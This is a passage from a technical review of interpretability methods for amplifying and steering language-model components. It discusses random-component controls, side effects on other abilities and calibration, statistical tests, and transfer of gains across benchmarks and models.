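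Their tests of different settings on MMLU-Pro biology questions are also less encouraging. The unchanged GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.4%. Multiplying the experts' weights by 10 raised the score to 77.0%, but so did multiplying them by 0.1, which weakens the experts instead of amplifying them. Three of the five expert-set sizes they tried lowered the score. The best setting gave 78.7%, which is the figure in their main results for biology.

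*TempoMoE* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested RICE on three models that answer questions about images, using six benchmarks for each. With RICE, accuracy was lower than the unchanged model's in 12 of the 18 cases and higher in 5, with an average loss of 2 points. The paper's own method adjusts the weights of a few experts linked to fast or slow reasoning. On easy questions it amplifies the fast experts and weakens the slow ones, and on hard questions it does the reverse. This raised accuracy in all 18 cases, by an average of 1.2 points.

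Most of these gains would be unconvincing individually, but gains in all 18 cases are hard to attribute to chance, even though the cases share models and questions. The method also used the same strength for every model and a separate set of questions for choosing the experts. Always favouring the same type of expert did not work as well. In the model where Zhang and colleagues tested this, always favouring the slow experts lowered overall accuracy from 75.6% to 74.8%, and always favouring the fast ones lowered it to 73.7%. Obidov and colleagues similarly found that, for attention heads, multipliers that depend on the input did much better than fixed ones.

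The most carefully designed of the 2026 experiments, *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026), found that boosting experts linked to planning, checking and other kinds of reasoning step "did not reliably improve accuracy". The team chose the settings on separate development questions and ran AIME 2026 with eight random seeds. Suppressing planning experts shortened answers by a median of 30.4% across four models and four benchmarks, while accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. Most of the removed planning came after the model had reached an answer and was about to check it again. With suppression, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose by 2.1 to 3.3 points in three of the models, but with 30 problems these gains could be noise.

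Some evidence suggests that better use of experts could raise accuracy. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions and compared the router's choice of experts at each token with other sets of the same size. On tokens where the model was unsure, they consistently found sets that made the correct next token more likely than the router's choice did. They could identify those sets because they already knew the next token. RICE works without that information and boosts the same two experts whenever the router picks them.

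## Testing whether the choice of components matters

If amplifying ten attention heads raises accuracy, a researcher may claim that the intervention works and that it works because those heads carry the ability. Comparing the result with the unchanged model tests only the first claim. To find out whether the choice of heads matters, the researcher has to apply the same intervention to other heads.

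Let B be the accuracy of the unchanged model, S the accuracy after intervening on the selected components, and R the average accuracy after intervening on random ones. The gain then splits into two parts:

S − B = (R − B) + (S − R)

R − B is the effect of the intervention regardless of which components it amplifies, and S − R is the additional effect of selecting them. S − R is often much smaller than R − B, so measuring it takes more data. If the same share of answers changes, detecting a difference one fifth as large takes 25 times as many questions.

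### An early warning from fact editing

Doubts about the value of selecting components began with attempts to edit single facts in a model. ROME, a 2022 editing method, changes one feed-forward weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Its inventors chose which layer to edit using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the name of the fact's subject.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used ROME to insert false answers at various layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for 652 facts it had completed correctly. If tracing were a good guide, edits would work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the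 variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variance to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, for which the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. Even then, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The goal closest to amplifying a component was "fact amplification", in which they changed the weights to make a true answer more probable, although the edit could change the weights in any way that helped.

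They concluded that tracing shows where information passes through the model, but not necessarily where a change can alter the answer, which is what someone editing the model needs to know. An edit in one layer may be able to override what several other layers have contributed.

### Random heads that work as well as selected ones

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, published in February 2025, contains the most direct test on attention heads. It starts from Kenneth Li's inference-time intervention, using probes to select 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B and adding a fixed vector to each head's output. The vector is the difference between that head's average outputs on true and false answers. Judge models rated the steered model's answers to TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness and informativeness, and the score was the product of the two ratings.

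With these simple vectors, the selected heads scored much higher than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

The researchers then trained the edit instead of computing it from averages. Training made true answers more probable relative to false ones, up to a set limit. If o is the vector of all head outputs in a layer and W is the layer's output matrix, the edit adds this to the residual stream:

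(a · o) × W b

Training sets both a and b, but b has to be zero except at the chosen heads. With this edit, the 16 selected heads did about as well as an edit with access to every head in the model. The random sets of heads that had failed with the simple vectors often did just as well. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the edit with access to every head, though none of the five had an accurate probe. So even a near-perfect edit at a single head doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

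The edit is not confined to a single head, because only b is restricted. The vector a covers all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at a random head can pick up a signal from neighbouring heads and write it to the residual stream through the random head. The experiment therefore tests where the model can receive a correction more than what each head computes.

The selected heads also kept a small advantage in multiple-choice accuracy, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers. The results of this study and the next one conflict, perhaps partly because the studies measured truthfulness differently.

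### Evidence that the choice matters

In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) also trained vectors at selected heads, but found that the selection helped. Their method first trains a separate multiplier for every dimension of every head's output, with a penalty that keeps most of them close to 1. It then selects the 3% of heads whose multipliers moved furthest, discards the multipliers, and trains a fixed offset for each selected head.

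They tested it on Gemma-7B and two Llama 2 models with three tasks: multiple-choice questions (TruthfulQA), questions whose answers follow from an invented fact (MQuAKE), and puzzles about family relationships (CLUTRR). They also trained offsets at random heads and at heads selected for one of the other tasks. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the three models.

| Heads that receive offsets | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
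|---|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged model) | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 |
| Random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 |
| Selected for TruthfulQA | 58.4 | 71.1 | 86.8 |
| Selected for MQuAKE | 49.8 | 73.0 | 88.7 |
| Selected for CLUTRR | 51.2 | 70.5 | 88.7 |

Offsets on heads selected for the task raised scores by an average of 34.9 points, and offsets on random heads raised them by 31.0 points, or 89% as much. Random heads achieved 78% of the selected heads' gain on TruthfulQA, 90% on MQuAKE and 98% on CLUTRR. MQuAKE and CLUTRR count only exact answers, and the models had no instruction training, so much of what the models learned from the offsets was probably the answer format.

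The remaining 4 points are still evidence that the choice of heads matters. On TruthfulQA, heads selected for that task did better than heads selected for another task in all six comparisons, and Yin and colleagues found all six differences significant at the 0.05 level. Heads selected for another task did slightly worse than random heads on TruthfulQA, so the method wasn't simply finding heads that help with every task. Three of the six differences were significant on MQuAKE, and only one was on CLUTRR.

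How the vector was obtained mattered far more than which heads it was added to. On TruthfulQA, the simple vectors of inference-time intervention averaged 31.9% at the heads with the best probes. Trained offsets reached 56.8% at heads selected in the same way and 52.0% at random heads.

The difference between selected and random heads is much larger when the heads are removed. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen looked for heads that weigh evidence. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C, varied how many there were of each, and measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed. Neither word was correct, so the strings tested only the response to the counts. They then searched for small sets of heads whose removal eliminated this response and whose outputs reproduced it when copied from a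 string with different counts.

To test whether the heads matter in ordinary language, they wrote questions with 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. The model answered 77.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The next table shows the effect of removing eight heads.

| Heads removed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share of the model's lead over guessing |
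|---|---|---|
| Selected on the report questions | 15.2 | 56% |
| Selected on the letter strings | 8.2 | 30% |
| Random, with the same number in each layer | 0.8 | 3% |

The heads selected on letter strings had ten times the effect of random ones, although the search used no sentences about open or closed items. In a second experiment at higher numerical precision, removing heads selected this way lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in the same model, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. The drops have no confidence intervals, and Li and colleagues selected the heads only once per model in this experiment.

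The letter strings in this test and the report questions both called for "yes" or "no", so the heads may help to produce those words regardless of the evidence, rather than weigh it. Consistent with this, a set of heads selected with one pair of answer words accounted for 77% of the response to the counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". The experiment also doesn't show that doubling these heads would raise the 77.2%.

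### A possible reconciliation

These results may conflict less than they seem, because some interventions can change a component in more ways than others. This explanation is an inference that has not been tested. The table compares changes to one head of a model the size of Alpaca-7B, where each head outputs 128 numbers and the residual stream has 4,096.

| Change to one head | Numbers to set | What it adds to the residual stream |
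|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1 | More or less of what the head already writes |
| Fixed offset | 128 | The same vector on every input, in any direction the head can write |
| Trained edit with a and b | 4,224 | A vector in any direction the head can write, with a strength that depends on the whole layer |

A trained vector can work through almost any head. Suppose that later layers would give the right answer if the residual stream moved in a direction u. A single head can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream. If that subspace were random, the best vector in it would have a cosine with u of about √(128/4,096) = 0.18. It would therefore have to be about 5.7 times as long as a vector pointing along u to move the stream equally far in that direction. It would also move the stream perpendicular to u, but training can look for a vector whose perpendicular component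 does little harm.

Unlike a trained vector, a multiplier g can only rescale a head's output. If that output is unrelated to the right answer, no value of g will make it related. The choice of heads should therefore matter a lot for multipliers, including the multiplier of 0 that removes a head, and much less for trained vectors.

Most of the evidence fits this pattern. In the Alpaca experiment, the advantage of the selected heads disappeared once training replaced the simple vectors. Random heads in COMPASS also received simple vectors and gained almost nothing. Constructive Circuit Amplification retrains the selected components freely, and its mask didn't help. Nur'aini and colleagues found that removing one circuit's heads did far more damage than removing random heads, but training them was hardly better than training random ones.

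*LoFiT* reports an average accuracy of 73.4% when heads are selected by the size of their trained multipliers, compared with 69.9% when they are selected by the size of trained offsets and 69.4% when they are chosen at random. Yin and colleagues suggest that multipliers are less prone to overfitting during selection because they can only strengthen or weaken what is already there. But much of the gap between multipliers and offsets comes from one poor result in the largest model. In the other two models, heads selected by offsets beat random heads by 2 to 3 points.

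The evidence is weakest for multipliers above 1, which are the ones amplification uses. RICE's selected experts did better on average than its random experts, but on too few problems to settle whether the choice matters. MathNeuro's random scaling raised scores in some models, and the explanation doesn't predict those gains unless they were noise. A direct test would train one multiplier per head and one offset per head on the same data, each at both selected and random heads. If the explanation is right, selected heads should beat random heads by a wide margin with multipliers but only a narrow one with offsets.

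### How a training objective inflates an effect

Training can also make a component look more important than it is. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) examines a puzzle in activation patching. Copying one learned direction of the model's internal state from one prompt to another often changes the answer more than copying the whole state does, even though the whole state contains that direction.

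Their two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Switching prompts changes the state by Δ = (1, 0), and the logit margin rises by 1 for each unit of movement along either coordinate, so its gradient is w = (1, 1). Copying only the part of Δ along a direction d of length 1 changes the margin by:

effect = (w · d) × (d · Δ)

A method trained to maximise this effect picks the direction halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees to each.

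| Part of the state copied | Change in the state | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Learned direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Copying the state only along the learned direction moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although switching prompts never changes that coordinate. Copying the rest of the state too would reverse this movement, so leaving the rest out makes the effect larger. With w = (0, 1), copying the whole state has no effect, but copying only along the learned direction still changes the margin by 0.5.

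The inflation was common in trained models. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested distributed alignment search, a standard method for learning such directions, on 90 tasks and 14 models. With the usual training objective, intervening on the learned direction just before the output had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The same was true at 16,489 of 18,221 places inside the six small models they mapped. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state instead of maximizing the effect.

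They measured the effects of copying states between prompts, so their figures don't apply directly to steering or amplification. But training a vector to raise the correct token's logit also rewards the use of directions that the head doesn't normally use. Separate multipliers for each dimension can exploit these directions too, but a single multiplier can't.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of every learned intervention beside the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. For a head, one could copy its entire output from a prompt that the model answers correctly. If this has no effect but a trained vector at the same head has a large one, the result shows how to control the model, not what the head does in it.

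### Recovering a gain and reproducing it

Patching can also compare two versions of a model. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Pythia-410M on three question sets, GSM8K, MMLU and PubMedQA. The PubMedQA questions are biomedical and have the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". Asiaee then copied the outputs of single components from each tuned model into the original. All 408 heads and feed-forward blocks were ranked by how much of the improvement they restored, measured by the log-probability of the reference answer followed by the end-of-text marker.

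| Questions | Improvement restored by the top five components | Share of the improvement due to the end marker | Accuracy before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34% | 6% | 2.0% → 3.5% |
| MMLU | 93% | 89% | 22.7% → 23.9% |
| PubMedQA | 103% | 60–63% | 40.4% → 54.1% |

Restoring over 90% with five components does not by itself show where a skill is stored, because the tuned model may not have learned the skill. It still scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, and it answered "yes" to 99.7% of the PubMedQA test questions. On those two sets, the five components carried mainly the habit of stopping after a short answer, and on PubMedQA probably also a preference for "yes". On GSM8K, where the end marker mattered little, they restored only a third.

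The ranking was also a poor guide to which blocks to train. Asiaee trained LoRA adapters in blocks selected by patching, in random blocks and in all blocks, using the same total number of parameters each time. The table gives the average loss on test questions (lower is better).

| Blocks trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
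| All | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

The selected blocks did worse than random ones on GSM8K and only slightly better on the other two sets. The comparison is an imperfect test of the ranking, because Asiaee picked the blocks by their attention heads, while most of the top components were feed-forward blocks. Still, it separates three things that papers on localisation tend to conflate: where a behaviour passes through the model, how much of it patching can restore, and whether training at those places can reproduce it.

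### Confidence intervals for comparing sets

A comparison between selected and random components also needs a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides methods for any score between 0 and 1. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within this distance of the measured one with probability of at least 1 − δ:

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

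For 200 questions and 95% confidence, this is 9.6 percentage points. The formula doesn't account for checking the result along the way and stopping when it looks good. A version that stays valid after any number of checks gives 19 points for the same 200 questions.

These intervals are wide because they allow for the worst possible variation between questions. A third method adapts to the observed variation and remains valid under repeated checks. Asiaee applied it to sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 Small, on the task of identifying who receives an object. Patching each set restored 96% to 97% of the correct behaviour. After 2,000 tests, the margin of error was 0.5 points with the adaptive method and 7 points with the simpler one.

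To compare two sets of components, one should run both on the same questions and compute the interval for the difference. In a small image-recognition network, Asiaee compared a designed way of shrinking the network with random pruning and found a difference of 3.3 points. The margin of error was 6.7 points with the simpler interval method and 1.6 with the adaptive one, so only the adaptive method gave an interval that excluded zero. Picking the best of several sets requires the same correction as picking the best of several multipliers.

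An interval of this kind describes only the uncertainty in the estimate. The sets of 3 and 13 heads had nearly the same recovery, and a narrower interval doesn't show which set better explains how the model does the task.

### A control protocol

Researchers who claim that particular components are responsible for an ability should compare them with three alternatives, using the same data, tuning effort and held-out questions for each.

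1. **Random components.** Draw sets with the same number of heads, neurons or experts in each layer as the selected set. Check that their outputs are of similar length as well, because doubling a large output changes the residual stream more than doubling a small one. Each random set needs its own search for the best multiplier, since the value that suits the selected components may be wrong for others. If r of R random sets do at least as well as the selected set, the p-value is (r + 1)/(R + 1), so it takes at least 19 random sets to reach 0.05.
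2. **Components from another task.** Run the same selection procedure on a task that needs a different ability but has the same answer format. For heads that seem to weigh evidence, this could be another set of yes-or-no questions. Heads that merely help to write "yes" or "no" would then turn up in both sets.
3. **An unrestricted update.** Apply the same kind of change to every component. For multipliers, this means training one for each head in the model, and for weight edits it means training all the weights on the same examples.

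The pattern of results determines which claim the evidence supports.

| Result on held-out questions | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Random sets gain as much as the selected set | The intervention works, but the choice of components doesn't matter |
| Random sets gain less, but components from the other task gain as much | The components are influential in general or help with the answer format |
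| The selected set beats both, but the unrestricted update gains much more | The choice matters, but the selected set leaves out components that would help |
| The selected set beats both and matches the unrestricted update | The selected components are enough for the whole gain |

Even with the last pattern, a different set of components might do equally well. Removing the selected components separately tests whether the original model relies on them.

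## Measuring side effects on other abilities

Components that pass all these controls may also contribute to other abilities. Amplifying them to improve arithmetic could make the model worse at other tasks, and the arithmetic score would not measure that decline.

### How a local change spreads

The most direct cause of a side effect is that the component is used for more than one task, as the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium are.

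Side effects can also arise in later layers, where the changed residual stream can make a head attend to a different token or a neuron activate when it normally wouldn't.

Normalisation also weakens everything that the researcher did not amplify. Suppose that a component's output has length 1, that the rest of the stream has length 10, and that the two are at right angles. Multiplying the component's output by g gives the stream a length of √(100 + g²), and normalisation divides every part of the stream by a number proportional to that length. If ten such components, all at right angles to each other, are each multiplied by g, the length is √(100 + 10g²). The table shows how strongly later layers receive the rest of the stream, compared with the unchanged model.

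| Multiplier g | One component amplified | Ten components amplified |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 99.5% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 97% | 82% |
| 12 | 64% | 27% |

The effect on attention is larger than these figures suggest. A head computes its attention scores by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key, and it reads both from the normalised stream. If both shrink to 82%, the scores shrink to 68%. Suppose that one token's score was 3 higher than another's, so that the head gave it 20 times as much attention. With ten components at a multiplier of 2.5, it gives that token only 7.6 times as much, and at a multiplier of 12 only 1.2 times. (This ignores whatever the amplified components themselves add to the queries and keys.)

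All three effects depend on the component's output h, and a multiplier changes nothing where h is zero. A neuron's output can be close to zero on unrelated text, but an attention head's rarely is, because its attention weights always add up to 1. Before running any benchmark, a researcher can measure the length of h on text from other tasks. If that length is tiny, a moderate multiplier should do little harm there.

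### Amplifying arithmetic neurons and testing poetry

Akhtar and colleagues tested whether amplifying neurons for one task in GPT-2 affected another. When they multiplied 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5, poetry fluency fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 made no meaningful difference to arithmetic.

They attribute the asymmetry to the order of the layers. A change in layer 8 carries into all later computation, including layer 21, but the arithmetic in layer 8 has already finished by the time the model reaches layer 21.

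This is true of the computation inside layer 8, but the model produces its answer to a sum at the end of the network. The result from layer 8 must first pass through the stream that the poetry neurons write to, then through two more layers and the final normalisation. A late change can override an early result, as it did when the same researchers changed sentiment answers by amplifying neurons in layer 21. So layer order alone doesn't explain why the arithmetic score stayed the same.

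A simpler possibility is that GPT-2's arithmetic was already too poor to get much worse. Its starting probabilities for the correct sums were so low that losing the ability completely would lower them by at most 2.6 percentage points. The poetry figure is hard to compare with this because fluency is not one of the four measures the paper defines.

Asymmetry also occurs between behaviours steered at the same layer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, added steering directions for dozens of behaviours to three models, using a single layer in each model. In 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

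The poetry result is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Akhtar and colleagues write that the layer 8 intervention has "almost no effect" on poetry, which they take as evidence that the neurons are specific to arithmetic. They also don't report a test with 15 random neurons from layer 8, which might have lowered fluency just as much.

A better experiment would amplify arithmetic neurons and poetry neurons separately in each layer, and measure the change in logits so that low starting probabilities don't hide a drop. If layer order is responsible, amplifying either kind of neuron should harm the other task more in layer 8 than in the other layer.

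### How many jobs a neuron has

If the fall in poetry fluency is real, the arithmetic neurons must have been active on poetry. Whether this is likely depends on how many kinds of input a neuron typically responds to. Anthropic (2023) stated the common view at the time, that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues still describe neurons as often mixed in this way.

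In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. (A neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation, because it can write its vector or the reverse.) Many jobs that seem unrelated developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% is a rough figure that depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

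*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion paper, found that most neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model have a single role or one that clearly dominates, although some have mixed roles. The model's predictions depended mostly on strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

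*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But the same output can serve unrelated topics. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Amplifying this neuron to improve answers about computer security would also affect answers about the Bible.

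If neurons mix unrelated concepts, amplifying arithmetic neurons could damage almost any ability, and only broad testing would find the damage. If most neurons have one function, the damage should fall mainly on related abilities, such as handling dates and prices, and a researcher could predict much of it from descriptions of the neurons. A loss in poetry fits the first view better. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the newer claims are about modern models, so the result is only weak evidence about which view is right for them.

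Amplifying a neuron could affect plenty of ordinary text even if the neuron has only one job, because it may be in use much of the time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, though the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At 21.5%, the average neuron is needed on roughly one token in five.

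Choosing neurons more carefully should reduce the risk. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons based on both what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, while Akhtar's rule considers only what makes them fire. Adding poetry, code and conversation to the neutral comparison text in Akhtar's rule would help exclude neurons that the model also uses for those tasks.

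### What steering does to other abilities

Most measurements of side effects come from steering by adding directions to a model's activations. They are an imperfect guide to amplification, because an added direction changes the activations even when a component's output is zero and multiplying it would have no effect.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison, covering 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. The researchers used each method to make replies mention a given concept, such as a topic or a kind of wording, and tracked eleven side effects. The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter model, scored from 0 to 2 by a judge model. "Relevance" is whether the reply still addresses the request, and the four other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

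| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR (trained directions in every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

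Steering with the simple difference between averages, the kind of vector that inference-time intervention uses, reduced relevance by nearly as much as it increased expression of the concept. Its side effects more than doubled in languages that were not used to make the vector. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt without doing more harm overall. At its chosen strength, A-PSR worsened the eleven measures by an average of 11% to 12% of their range.

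Some of this loss comes from the task, because a reply that has to mention an unrelated concept will be less relevant. Raising accuracy involves no such conflict. AUSteer is the closest of these methods to amplification because it is the only one that multiplies selected units. On the smaller model, it gained less than 0.1 on a score that combines concept, relevance and fluency.

How much steering lowers scores on general benchmarks depends heavily on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B. One stayed within about 3 points of the original MMLU score, while another lost 16 points when steering towards honesty. The latter was supposed to steer only tokens that looked dishonest, but it misclassified neutral tokens and so steered harmless text as well.

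Ong and colleagues measured changes in behaviour in the most detail, scoring replies on 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, and the median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The side effects therefore came mostly from what the directions represent, so a test with random components may greatly underestimate the harm that influential ones can do.

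About 64% of the variation in these effects lay along one axis, from brief replies to elaborate ones. Writing out more working can raise a score by itself, as it probably did with COMPASS, so researchers should report answer length along with the score.

Safety can get worse while scores on general benchmarks stay almost the same. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed MMLU and TriviaQA scores by less than 5%, but made attempts to trick the models into answering harmful requests succeed more often. Some researchers try to predict this risk by checking whether a steering direction resembles the direction for refusal. Ong and colleagues found that this similarity had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so low similarity does not show that steering is safe.

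There is less evidence on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. The comparison of 23 methods covers eleven side effects, but calibration is not among them. Ong's study includes disclosing uncertainty, which is the closest behaviour to calibration in that study, but a model can express more doubt without directing it at the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

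Amplification may well affect calibration, since normalisation can change confidence without changing the answer. If the final normalisation shrinks a margin from 2.0 to 1.64, the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.88 to 0.84. To test for this, one can group answers by probability and compare each group's average probability with its share of correct answers.

### A test battery

The next table lists a reasonable minimum set of tests for a general-purpose model. The last column gives the smallest loss of accuracy that each test has an 80% chance of detecting. The calculation uses the formula for paired comparisons from the discussion of AIME, with one answer per question, and assumes that the intervention changes 10% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

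| Test | What it measures | Questions | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 14,042 | 0.7 points |
| GSM8K, unless mathematics is the target | Multi-step problems | 1,319 | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 817 | 3.1 points |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 541 | 3.8 points |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | Refusing when it should | 100 | 8.9 points |
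| JailbreakBench, harmless requests | Answering when it should | 100 | 8.9 points |

The safety tests are the least sensitive because they are so short, so sampling several replies to each request helps. Measuring the loss on a few hundred pages of ordinary text also helps, because it quickly reveals general damage. The tests should also cover at least one ability closely related to the target, such as reading dates and tables when the edit targets arithmetic.

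An unchanged MMLU average can hide a large loss in one subject. If accuracy falls by 20 points in a subject with 100 questions, the model gets 20 fewer of the 14,042 questions right, which lowers the average by 0.14 points, too little to detect. Gains in other subjects can also cancel a loss. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), steering that made models less sensitive to an argument's content sharply lowered scores on factual subjects in a multilingual version of MMLU, while formal logic was often less affected.

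If each of the 57 subjects is tested separately at the 0.05 level, about three will look significant by chance. A good compromise is to choose four or five groups of subjects in advance and test each group. A group of 3,500 questions is large enough to reveal a loss of about 1.5 points.

MMLU also requires only a one-letter answer, so it can miss damage that builds up as the model writes. Suppose an intervention has a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer at each token. It would hardly affect one-token answers, but it would derail 39% of 500-token answers. Some tests therefore need to call for long answers.

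A loss that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence of safety if the test was small. A better method is to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. If the intervention does no harm and 10% of answers change, ruling out a loss of 1 percentage point takes about 6,200 questions (with one-sided 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success). MathNeuro's stable off-target scores don't establish that multipliers much larger than the ones it used are safe.

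When a score falls, weakening the same components can help explain why. If a multiplier of 1.2 lowers the score and 0.8 raises it, the components probably work against that ability. If both lower it, the model may need those components at close to their normal strength. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check by reversing steering directions that had slightly raised MMLU scores. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, so they depended on the direction and did not come from just any small disturbance.

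### Signs of too much amplification

Very strong interventions often produce obviously broken text. Common signs are repeated words or sentences, a sudden change of language, and answers that run to the length limit. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the model collapsed on MMLU when older steering methods, at their best settings, acted on every token. It wrote fragments of web addresses instead of answers. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed under extreme multipliers and could not solve any AIME problems.

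Pushing on a single neuron can be enough to make a model's replies incoherent. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* describes an experiment that added each neuron's output vector to the residual stream, in both directions, and asked the model "Who are you?". The first push was 1.25 times the typical length of the stream. If the reply was incoherent, the question was retried with up to three weaker pushes. The 884,736 combinations of neuron and direction required about a million retries, so at least 38% of the first replies must have been incoherent.

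Milder damage is easier to miss, and an automatic score may fall for reasons other than lost ability. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that a steered model often solved school mathematics problems correctly but lost marks because its answers were not in the expected format. Someone should read a sample of answers at each multiplier, including some the grader marked wrong, and count the incorrect, incomplete and unreadable ones separately.

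The multiplier that gives the best target score may already harm other abilities. Ong and colleagues first found the range of strengths at which each direction left the text intact, then measured side effects at five points within that range. Running the whole test battery at several multipliers would likewise show where losses begin, and accepting a slightly smaller gain on the target task may avoid most of them. In *Abstract Activation Spaces*, for example, the best steering strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 largely preserved fluency, which deteriorated significantly only from 0.8 upwards.

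## Testing whether a gain carries over to new data, tasks and models

Stable scores on other benchmarks show only that amplifying the components did little harm there. Anyone who wants to use the amplification also needs to know whether the gain extends to questions, tasks and models other than those used to choose the components.

A test of transfer keeps the components and the multiplier fixed and changes one of these conditions. Running the whole search again on a second model is useful too, but it tests the search method, not the components found in the first model. There are five steps, roughly in order of distance:

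1. New items from the same benchmark. These can still resemble the old items closely, as in Constructive Circuit Amplification, where both came from the same 100 templates.
2. Another benchmark of the same skill, such as competition problems for heads chosen on school mathematics.
3. Another skill, such as programming or chemistry.
4. Another model.
5. The same model after further training. Developers update models often, so this step determines how long a set of components stays useful.

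The table lists the main studies by the farthest step they tested.

| Study | Farthest step | Result there |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Scaling | New items | Added vectors lost much of their lead over multipliers |
| COMPASS | Another benchmark | +10.7 and +14.8 points on GSM-Plus, +1.2 and +13.7 on HARP |
| ThinkEdit | Another benchmark | +0.3 to +0.5 points on MATH-500 |
| V-SEAM | Another benchmark | +0.8 to +1.8 points on POPE |
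| MathNeuro | Another skill | Reading and general knowledge hardly changed |
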